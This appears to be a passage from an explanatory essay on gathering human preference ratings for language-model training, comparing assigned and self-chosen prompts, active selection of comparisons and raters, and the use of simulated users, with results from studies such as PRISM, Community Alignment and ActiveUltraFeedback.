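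For a separate survey by Zhang and colleagues, the polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in the same five countries and showed each of them 20 prompts, picked at random from a set of 60. About 1,000 people in each country saw each prompt, enough to estimate that country's preferences on it with a margin of error of around 3 points. One of the four responses to each prompt was the ordinary output of a Llama model, and the other three expressed different values. Americans chose the ordinary response 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%.

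Differences in topic can't explain a gap that large, because every country received almost the same prompts. Differences in taste or translation might explain it. So might differences in how carefully people answered, since someone clicking at random would choose the ordinary response 25% of the time.

Among people who chose one of the other three responses, the proportions who preferred religious or traditional answers and who preferred secular ones were similar across countries. But countries differ sharply in the older international survey from which the team took these values. The team suspects its own prompts were too ordinary to bring out national differences. If so, the result applies to everyday requests such as travel tips and blog headlines, and people in different countries may still disagree about topics such as abortion.

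Ten raters per prompt are far fewer than a thousand. When they split evenly, the margin of error is about 31 points, so a researcher has to pool many prompts to compare groups. Sharing prompts also reduces variety. If $m$ people judge each prompt and $\rho$ is the correlation between their judgments of the same prompt, then $n$ ratings contain about as much information about the topic as

$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

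ratings of separate prompts. With ten people per prompt and a correlation of 0.2, 1,000 ratings are worth about 360. Collectors who want to measure disagreement should share prompts, while those who want to cover a topic should mostly use new ones. Community Alignment does both, since the prompts with at least ten raters could account for as little as 11% of its comparisons.

Assigning topics was easier than recruiting a balanced group of raters. Zhang and colleagues gave the recruitment company targets for age, gender, ethnicity and education, but 69% of the Indian raters were men. People over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call. After a second round of recruitment, the team could assemble a subset of 2,215 people that roughly matched its targets for age, gender and ethnicity, but not for education. A site that assigns questions about pensions may therefore still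 get few answers from older people.

### When no response offers what people want

Raters also can't express a preference for a kind of response they aren't shown. When Zhang and colleagues sent GPT-4o the message "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" four times, every reply began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. A rater who wanted a push to get back to work couldn't have shown that by choosing among these replies.

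To solve this, they ask one model for all four responses at once and instruct it to represent diverse values. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes similar ones less likely. GPT-4o's new set included a suggestion to talk through the task and a warning that chatting might be another way to delay.

Across the models tested, 15% of sets of four independently generated responses included at least one that leaned towards traditional values, and 30% included at least one that leaned towards survival values. With the new instruction, which named neither kind of value, these figures rose to 60% and 53%. About four in ten sets still had no response that leaned towards traditional values, and nearly half had none that leaned towards survival values.

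The team then tested whether this affects training. They used PRISM's opening prompts but replaced the human choices with those of a GPT-4o judge that favoured one kind of value. They trained Llama models to match the judge's choices with direct preference optimization, which uses comparisons to adjust a language model without a separate reward model. The table shows how often the judge rated the trained 8-billion-parameter model's answers closer to that value than the original model's, where 50% means no change.

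| Value the judge favoured | One model, independent responses | 21 models, independent responses | One model, deliberately varied responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

Varying one model's responses worked much better than collecting responses from 21 different models. It gave the best result in 31 of the 32 combinations of value, training method and model size. The exception was steering the smaller model towards survival values by showing it examples, without any training.

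The experiment shows that a model can learn a consistent preference once the responses differ. It doesn't show that the method captures what people want, because an AI both supplied the choices and graded the results. On 120 hand-labelled comparisons, the judge was right 86% of the time about traditional and secular values and 78% about survival and self-expression. Responses written to represent values can also sound forced, as when one of Llama's replies to the procrastinator began, "As someone who values productivity". Zhang and colleagues kept an ordinary response in the first set of each Community Alignment conversation, which seems wise because many people in the survey chose it.

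The prompts in this experiment came from PRISM's participants, so the method doesn't depend on assigned topics. A site that lets people ask anything could start varying its responses right away.

### What assignment costs

Raters assigned a prompt may not know or care much about its subject. Suppose 70% of people with a view on tenancy law prefer one of two answers. If half of the assigned raters have no view and choose at random, that answer will win only 60% of the time. Its lead over an even split is halved, so detecting it takes about four times as many ratings. Indifferent raters may also do worse than guess, for example by favoring whichever answer sounds more confident.

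Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the people in their survey might have used different criteria for their own questions. A site could measure such differences by using the same design as *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025), in which the user and three outsiders, who had to imagine being the user, assessed each conversation. The site could then trust outsiders' ratings only on topics where they match the users' own.

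Written standards can also help raters with unfamiliar subjects. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues told code raters to check whether the code had enough comments and followed established styles. That suits code, but there are no comparable standards for consoling somebody. Ratings made this way also measure how well a response meets the standards, whereas Zhang and colleagues told raters to rely solely on their own opinions.

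Assigned prompts can also be less natural. Community Alignment used a Llama model to write its preset prompts and to add detail when they were too generic. Its example of a better prompt asks for a company culture statement for a luxury hair salon chain. Few raters have ever needed such a statement, so they may judge responses differently than they would judge help with their own work.

The most serious drawback of assigning topics is that researchers choose them instead of participants. Zhang and colleagues told Llama not to write preset prompts about physical or mental health, politics, misinformation, hate speech or human rights. There are understandable reasons to keep such material away from paid workers, but topic choice probably distorts ratings most on some of these subjects, and the shared prompts offer almost no evidence about them. Raters could bring up politics or religion in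 their own prompts, but then the ratings would again come from the people who cared most about those subjects.

The team also favoured the kinds of request that people had disagreed about most in the survey. This follows the same logic as Neyman allocation, but it means the dataset probably overstates how much people disagree about chatbot answers in general.

Mixing preset and self-written prompts doesn't guarantee a neutral range of subjects either. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined the claims that users make in several preference datasets. A larger share of the claims in Community Alignment were about morality, relationships and how people see themselves, while those in HH-RLHF were mostly factual. Asking people to talk about their values would produce that kind of difference.

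### The case for letting people choose

Kirk and colleagues let PRISM's participants write their own prompts because this is closer to real chatbot use and because they wanted to see how varied the conversations would be. They also see participation as a matter of justice, with people contributing what they know about their own communities' needs. They accept that letting participants choose their prompts makes controlled experiments harder and reduces statistical power.

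The prompts are the best argument for letting participants choose their own topics. Participants asked about Bolivia's access to the sea, whether pisco is Chilean or Peruvian, why Australians voted no in the referendum on an Indigenous Voice, and whether someone who moves from the UK to Portugal can still get a state pension. A research team in Oxford would probably not have listed all of these. A list written that summer also could not have included the war that began in October 2023, which accounts for most of the 320 prompts on Israel and Palestine.

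This is a strong case for letting people decide which questions a dataset should contain, but a weaker one for having only the person who asked a question judge the answers. Bolivians may be the right people to raise sea access, but a developer who wants to know how Chileans would receive the answer needs Chileans to judge it too.

### Mixed designs

Different people can write the prompts and rate the responses. A site could let everyone write prompts, sort them by topic, and then give each rater a few that strangers wrote, picked at random within each topic. The prompts would be natural, the site could set the number of ratings per topic, and the raters' motives would no longer determine what they judged. Datasets built from archived prompts, such as HelpSteer3-Preference, come close to this design, but their raters never judge responses to their own prompts, so nobody can compare the response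 an asker prefers with the one a stranger prefers.

That comparison would show how much topic choice affects the ratings. In the earlier example with groups A and B, the blunt answer about end-of-life care won 73% of the ratings from people who asked, compared with 45% in the population. A hundred randomly assigned ratings would have a margin of error of about 10 points, small enough to detect that 28-point difference. If the assigned and self-chosen ratings agreed on recipes, the site could keep using its cheap self-chosen ratings there and use assigned ones only for other topics. Detecting a bias of 3 points would take over a thousand assigned ratings, but a bias that small seldom changes which answer wins.

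Assigning a modest share of prompts may also be enough to improve training. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's simulation, the best reward model achieved over half of the possible gain on unfamiliar combinations of rater and prompt when only a tenth of the comparisons broke the usual link between the two. Real groups may behave differently, but the result suggests that a site could let users choose the topic in most conversations.

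Community Alignment already allows a related test. The same people judged preset prompts and wrote their own, so a researcher could check whether people who chose to write about religion judged the preset prompts differently from everyone else. Zhang and colleagues list the relationship between what people ask and what they prefer as future work. But raters always saw the preset prompts first, which may have influenced what they asked, so a new study could vary the order.

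Researchers need writers' consent to show their prompts to strangers, and people are least likely to give it for questions about an illness, a debt or a marriage. Researchers could write substitutes with the personal details changed, but they would have fewer real questions on these subjects to work from.

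## Can targeted elicitation find and fill what is missing?

A quota for tenancy law helps only if someone already knows that the site lacks ratings on it. Targeted elicitation means seeking out the prompts, comparisons or people for which the existing data is weakest. In active learning, its most studied form, the collector starts with a pool of unrated prompts and responses. A reward model trained on the existing ratings predicts the winner of each possible comparison and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The collector then asks people about the comparisons that should reduce the uncertainty most, retrains the model on their answers, and repeats until the budget runs out.

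### Which comparisons are informative?

Liu, Shi and Sun explain the usual rule with a simple reward model, in which a response's score is a weighted sum of its features, $r(x,y) = \eta^{\top}\phi(x,y)$. Here $\phi$ is a list of numbers describing the prompt and response, and $\eta$ holds the weights that the model has to learn. For a comparison $q$, let $\Delta\phi(q)$ be the difference between the two responses' features, and let $p$ be the model's current estimate of the chance that the first response wins. The information that a rating would give about the weights is

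$$I(q) = p(1-p)\,\Delta\phi(q)\,\Delta\phi(q)^{\top}$$

A comparison is therefore most useful when the responses differ a lot but the model gives each about an even chance of winning. If the model already gives one response a 95% chance, $p(1-p)$ falls from its maximum of 0.25 to about 0.05, so the rating is about a fifth as useful.

The D-optimal criterion picks the set of comparisons $Q$ that maximizes

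$$\log\det\Big(\sum_{q \in Q} I(q)\Big)$$

The determinant, written $\det$, grows as the combined uncertainty about all the weights shrinks.

Suppose a reward model has one weight for how much people like detail in programming answers and another for how much they like it in tenancy law answers. Every comparison pairs a detailed answer with a brief one, and votes split evenly, so each rating adds 0.25 units of information about its own topic. The determinant of the information matrix is the product of the two topics' totals. The site has 900 ratings on programming and 100 on tenancy law, and can collect 100 more.

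| | Information on programming | Information on tenancy law | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 225 | 25 | 5,625 |
| 100 more ratings on programming | 250 | 25 | 6,250 |
| 100 more ratings on tenancy law | 225 | 50 | 11,250 |

The criterion puts all 100 ratings into tenancy law. With more ratings to allocate, it would keep adding to tenancy law until both topics had 900, then divide the rest equally. It ignores how often people ask about a topic and how much harm a mistake does, so a third topic, such as knitting patterns, would get as many ratings as tenancy law.

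Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that rules like this one waste ratings on comparisons whose winner is already clear. Suppose the model estimates a lead of 3 points in one pair of responses, with a margin of error of 2, and a lead of 0.1 points in another, with a margin of 0.6. A rule based only on the margins would select the first pair, although its winner is clear. Zhao and Jun subtract the estimated lead from the margin of error and select the pair with the largest result, which here is the second.

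The rule can greatly reduce the number of ratings needed. In a simple case with ten separate weights, nine equal to 1 and one equal to 0.1, the analysis implies that using margins alone would take roughly nine times as many ratings, ignoring constants. But the analysis assumes that no pair is exactly tied. Like Neyman allocation, the rule could waste ratings on nearly identical replies to a greeting.

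### How well does active selection work?

Zhao and Jun tested their selection rule on HH-RLHF. They used a small language model to represent the texts and trained only the layer that turns those representations into scores. They added 50 comparisons at a time and averaged the results over 50 runs. Models trained on comparisons chosen by their rule predicted held-out choices better than models trained on comparisons chosen by random selection, D-optimal selection or three other methods. D-optimal selection did well early and then levelled off.

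Active selection can create topic gaps as well as fill them. A simulation in the same paper included 60 easy comparisons on varied questions and 40 hard ones that nearly all depended on the same question. A common selection rule, which always picks the comparison closest to a tie, concentrated on the hard group and left the other questions with few ratings.

*ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) used active selection to train language models without a separate reward model. In each round, it drew 1,000 prompts at random, had the model write three responses to each, and chose 50 of the resulting 3,000 pairs for labelling. It calculated how training on each pair would change the model's parameters, and favoured pairs whose effect differed most from those already chosen. This is close to D-optimal selection, but without the $p(1-p)$ term.

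The method beat random selection and two earlier methods at summarizing Reddit posts and writing long answers to questions, with three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. However, the same reward model, trained on human ratings, supplied the new labels and graded the results. Lin and colleagues note that the gap between the methods shrinks on larger models and would probably shrink on very noisy data.

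They also found that the most useful data depends on the model. They trained two versions of Gemma 2B on different material, then compared three sets of preference data on each. One set gave the best win rate for one version and the worst for the other. Ratings chosen to fill one model's gaps may therefore be less useful for its successor.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) ran a larger comparison. For each prompt, 30 open models wrote responses, and a group of small reward models estimated each response's score and how uncertain that score was. A selection rule then picked two responses, and an AI judge chose the better one. The table shows how much the resulting data improved a reward model and, averaged over four benchmarks, a language model. The paper treats differences below 2 points for reward models and 0.8 points for language models as noise.

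| Rule for choosing the two responses | Language model's gain | Reward model's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.6 points | 27.8 points |
| Most uncertain pair (InfoMax) | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two responses likely to be the best (DTS) | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| One likely good, one likely bad (DRTS) | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | 12.0 | 33.9 |

Choosing the most uncertain pair produced a worse language model than choosing at random, and for the reward model any improvement over random was within noise. Two new rules, designed to pick pairs that differ in quality, did much better. With them, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons trained a better language model than 60,000 random ones. The saving was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 comparisons to match the full dataset.

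This seems to contradict Zhao and Jun, who recommend asking about close calls. However, they mainly measured how often a reward model predicts the winner, whereas a pair with a clear winner is useful for giving a language model a clean example to imitate. Close calls may matter more for filling a topic gap, because a reward model can learn from other subjects to reject terrible answers about tenancy law, but it can't learn from them how to choose between two decent ones.

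Melikidze and colleagues' rules can't fill a topic gap because they are only for choosing between responses. The pipeline processes every prompt it receives, so the data covers only the topics already in the prompt collection. The team lists prompt selection as future work.

### Is random selection good enough?

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) let a selection rule choose the prompts and found little benefit. The study trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters on prompts from HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, with AI judges supplying the labels. The active method chose the prompts on which the model's responses were least predictable, then the response pairs with the largest predicted gap in quality. It gave no consistent improvement in win rate over random selection, and each round took about 20 times as long.

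The one clear advantage of active selection was stability. When Gemma 2B was trained on harmlessness data with random selection, its average score on general benchmarks fell by 10 to 12 points under two of the judges, because some runs collapsed. With active selection, the score barely changed. Stronger models showed much smaller differences.

Oh and colleagues also looked for large gaps in quality, so their result may seem to conflict with that of Melikidze and colleagues. The results may differ because Oh and colleagues took all their responses to a prompt from the same model, and these vary less than responses from 30 models.

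The study is good evidence against using this kind of active selection when the pool already resembles the prompts that matter, but it is much weaker evidence about topic gaps. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't control the prompts for topic or difficulty, and they tested only one active method. Random selection also reproduces any imbalance in the pool. If 0.6% of the pool is about tenancy law, 1,000 random choices will include about six comparisons on it.

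An average score would show little of the benefit of fixing this. Suppose active selection raised a reward model's accuracy on tenancy law from 55% to 75%. On a test set with the same 0.6% share, overall accuracy would rise by 0.12 points, too little to notice. None of these four studies deliberately left a subject short of ratings to test whether active selection would find it, and none compared active selection with a simple quota for each topic. A quota is the more relevant comparison once a collector has sorted the pool by subject, because it then takes almost no extra work.

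### Choosing the rater as well as the conversation

A rating on tenancy law may be more informative from a housing lawyer than from someone who has never rented. Liu, Shi and Sun describe methods that account for this by giving each rater $j$ a reliability $\beta_j$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, j) = \sigma\big(\beta_j\,[r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)]\big)$$

A rater with a high reliability, $\beta_j$, nearly always picks the response with the higher score, while one with a $\beta_j$ of zero picks at random. When two responses are evenly matched, doubling a rater's reliability makes the rating four times as informative about the scores. Many of these methods assume a rater is equally reliable on every subject. The three researchers' method, dual active learning, lets reliability vary with the type of conversation and uses the D-optimal criterion to choose the conversation and the rater together. It could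 send tenancy questions to the lawyer and code to a programmer.

This method would help with subjects where raters make mistakes, but it could worsen a topic gap caused by an unusual set of raters. The formula assumes that all raters share the same underlying scores and differ only in how reliably they follow them. Suppose landlords supply nearly all the ratings on tenancy law, and tenants prefer different answers. The scores would fit the landlords' preferences. Tenants would often choose the lower-scoring answer, so the method would class them as unreliable and stop asking them.

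A safer version would let the scores depend on the rater. Liu, Shi and Sun describe reward models that do this by taking information about the rater as an input. If the model had a separate weight for each combination of group and topic, tenants' views on tenancy law would count as poorly known, and the D-optimal criterion would select more of those questions for tenants. The collector would still need tenants among the raters and a way to identify them.

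### What active selection can't see

If nobody has written a prompt about funeral costs, no selection rule can choose one. Zhao and Jun's guarantee, for example, covers only the comparisons in the pool. A larger pool from the same volunteers would help only with subjects they raise occasionally.

Active selection can also miss a gap that the pool could fill, because a reward model can be confidently wrong. In the programming and tenancy example, the model had a separate weight for detail on each topic. If it had a single weight for both, it would count the 900 programming ratings as information about tenancy law, and the calculation would no longer show a shortage. Those ratings could not show that tenants want more detail than programmers do.

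The earlier reward model that learned about conciseness only from summaries is an extreme case. It would score the worse story in that example −1 and the better one −16. With a gap that large, $p(1-p)$ is almost zero, so the D-optimal criterion would skip the comparison that could correct the mistake. Using several reward models to estimate uncertainty, as Melikidze and colleagues did, may not help if all of them learned from the same summaries.

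One-sided ratings are just as hard to spot. Nearly all of the site's pension ratings come from people over 55. A model trained on them could still make confident predictions about pensions, so active selection would collect ratings on other topics instead. A collector should therefore reserve some ratings for randomly chosen comparisons on each topic, judged by randomly chosen people, and check whether the model's predictions of those ratings are as accurate as its confidence implies.

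### Widening the pool

A developer with access to chat logs can find missing topics by sorting the logs into narrow topics and listing those that don't appear in the ratings. The sample of logs has to be large to catch rare topics. A topic that makes up one conversation in 1,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of 1,000 conversations, and a 5% chance of being absent from a sample of 3,000.

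The comparison also goes out of date. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) went back to 530 of PRISM's participants about two years after the original study. The share who used language models daily had risen from 5% to 32%, while the share who had never used one had fallen from 19% to 2%. Logs from 2023 would have contained nothing from that 19%. A collector could look at what people who still don't use chatbots ask elsewhere, such as on a housing charity's advice line.

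Once a collector knows that a subject is missing, returning to existing raters can be a cheap way to cover it. PRISM had few opening prompts on health. For PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues asked each returning participant for one set of conversations about emotional wellbeing and three that followed PRISM's original instructions. The wellbeing sets produced about 530 opening prompts from people who hadn't chosen the subject themselves. Participants earned £12 an hour and took 52 minutes on average, so pay for the whole experiment came to roughly £5,500.

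The new conversations also tested whether the gap had done any harm. Kirk and colleagues had trained a Llama model on PRISM's ratings, and participants preferred it to the original Llama model. Its advantage on emotional wellbeing didn't differ significantly from its advantage on the subjects PRISM had covered. That is encouraging, but the trained model also wrote longer and more flattering answers, which participants tended to reward. Those general traits may explain its advantage on emotional wellbeing, even if it hadn't learned what people want when they are distressed.

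General panels are a poor way to reach people in rare situations. If one adult in 200 faced eviction last year, finding 100 of them would mean screening about 20,000 people. A tenants' union or a court advice desk could find them much faster, though people who seek help probably differ from those who don't. A collector who recruited through several routes and recorded which one each person came through could at least check whether the groups from different routes disagree.

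Experts and people with a stake in a subject contribute different things. A housing lawyer can tell whether an answer misstates the notice period, while someone who has received an eviction notice can tell whether the answer was clear enough to act on, and may ask questions that wouldn't occur to the lawyer. If an answer has to be both correct and usable, the collector needs both kinds of rater and should keep their ratings separate, so that a popular but wrong answer doesn't score higher than an accurate one.

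Recruitment can also reveal a previously hidden motive. In the earlier example, a site couldn't correct its ratings on end-of-life care because it didn't know which raters were caring for a dying relative. If it recruited some raters through a carers' charity, it would know they were carers and could compare their preferences with other people's. It would still need an estimate of the share of carers in the population before combining the two.

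### Asking people why

Asking for reasons is another way to uncover motives. Suppose two people prefer a gentle answer about end-of-life care to a blunt one. One writes that the blunt answer was frightening, and the other writes that it gave the wrong dose of morphine. Their votes are identical, but the second person might prefer a blunt answer that got the dose right. A collector who reads a few hundred reasons like these can see which comparisons to collect next, such as pairs that differ in tone but contain the same facts.

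PRISM-X suggests that people's broad aims are stable enough to be worth recording. Kirk and colleagues showed participants their own descriptions of ideal AI behaviour from two years earlier, and 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. Just under half edited the text when offered the chance, mostly making small changes.

Turning such statements into better answers is harder. In the same experiment, participants saw opening responses from four models and picked their favourite. One model's instructions contained the participant's demographics and sometimes a summary of their stated and past preferences. People chose it 18% of the time, compared with 22% for the same kind of model without the instructions. Its shorter answers explain much of the difference, and the models were small by current standards. Still, a description of what people want may not be able to replace their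 ratings, and their reasons seem more useful for deciding what to ask next.

### Can simulated users stand in for missing people?

A language model can play a tenant, a carer or a pensioner on any subject at almost no cost. Kirk and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o repeat the PRISM-X experiment as each participant, using that person's demographics, values and description of ideal AI behaviour. In one version, the simulated user ranked the real person's four conversations. In the other, it held and ranked its own conversations.

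| | Chose the person's favourite model |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 25% |
| Simulated user with its own conversations | 32% |
| Simulated user reading the person's conversations | 40% |
| The person's own ratings, compared with their ranking | 69% |

The simulated users did much better on the overall ranking, where their scores for the models correlated with people's at 0.98 or higher. But that ranking contained only four models, and one of the two versions reversed the top two. A developer might use simulated users to spot a clearly worse model, but they would be a weak substitute for a particular tenant's judgment.

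The simulated users' choices also depended heavily on the order of the models. Those with their own conversations ranked the first model best 45% of the time and the last model best 7% of the time, although the order was random. People ranked the first model best 24% of the time and the last model best 29% of the time.

The simulated users' choice of topics is the strongest evidence against using them to find topic gaps. Given the same broad instructions as the participants, they favoured familiar policy debates such as remote work and universal basic income. Only real people raised abortion, the Israel–Palestine conflict or immigration to the UK, or discussed events that happened after GPT-4o's training. Simulated users were also much more alike than real ones, most of all on emotional wellbeing. A collector who relied on them to find missing topics would probably overlook the sensitive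 and recent ones, which are among the most likely to be missing already.

Kirk and colleagues used an old model, GPT-4o, and a simple way of assigning roles. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 simulators, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two models trained specifically to imitate users. The team took 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat, told each simulator what the real user had wanted, and let it hold its own conversation. They then had a language model describe how each real and simulated user behaved, and sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters. The table shows how much the distribution of simulated users across the clusters differed from that of real users, where 0 means no difference.

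| | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| A second set of real users | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| UserLM-8b, trained on real users' messages | 0.35 | 0.41 |

Even the best simulators differed from real users much more than a second set of real users did. UserLM-8b did best on writing, but its training data overlapped with the test conversations. Mixing two dissimilar simulators sometimes reduced the gap slightly. On coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro often failed to match real users' terse, businesslike manner and added greetings, thanks and enthusiasm that they seldom expressed.

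Mehri and colleagues gave every simulator a real user's goal, so their study doesn't test whether newer models would choose more realistic subjects. It does show that naming the subject isn't enough to make a simulated user behave like a real one. The gap between simulated and real users was also larger on writing than on coding, which suggests that simulation may work less well for subjects where tone and taste matter most.

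Simulated users are better suited to drafting prompts than to supplying ratings. A model could write 50 questions about tenancy law, and tenants could then cross out the unrealistic ones, reword the rest and add what was missing before anyone rated an answer. If new groups of tenants keep adding problems, the list is still incomplete.
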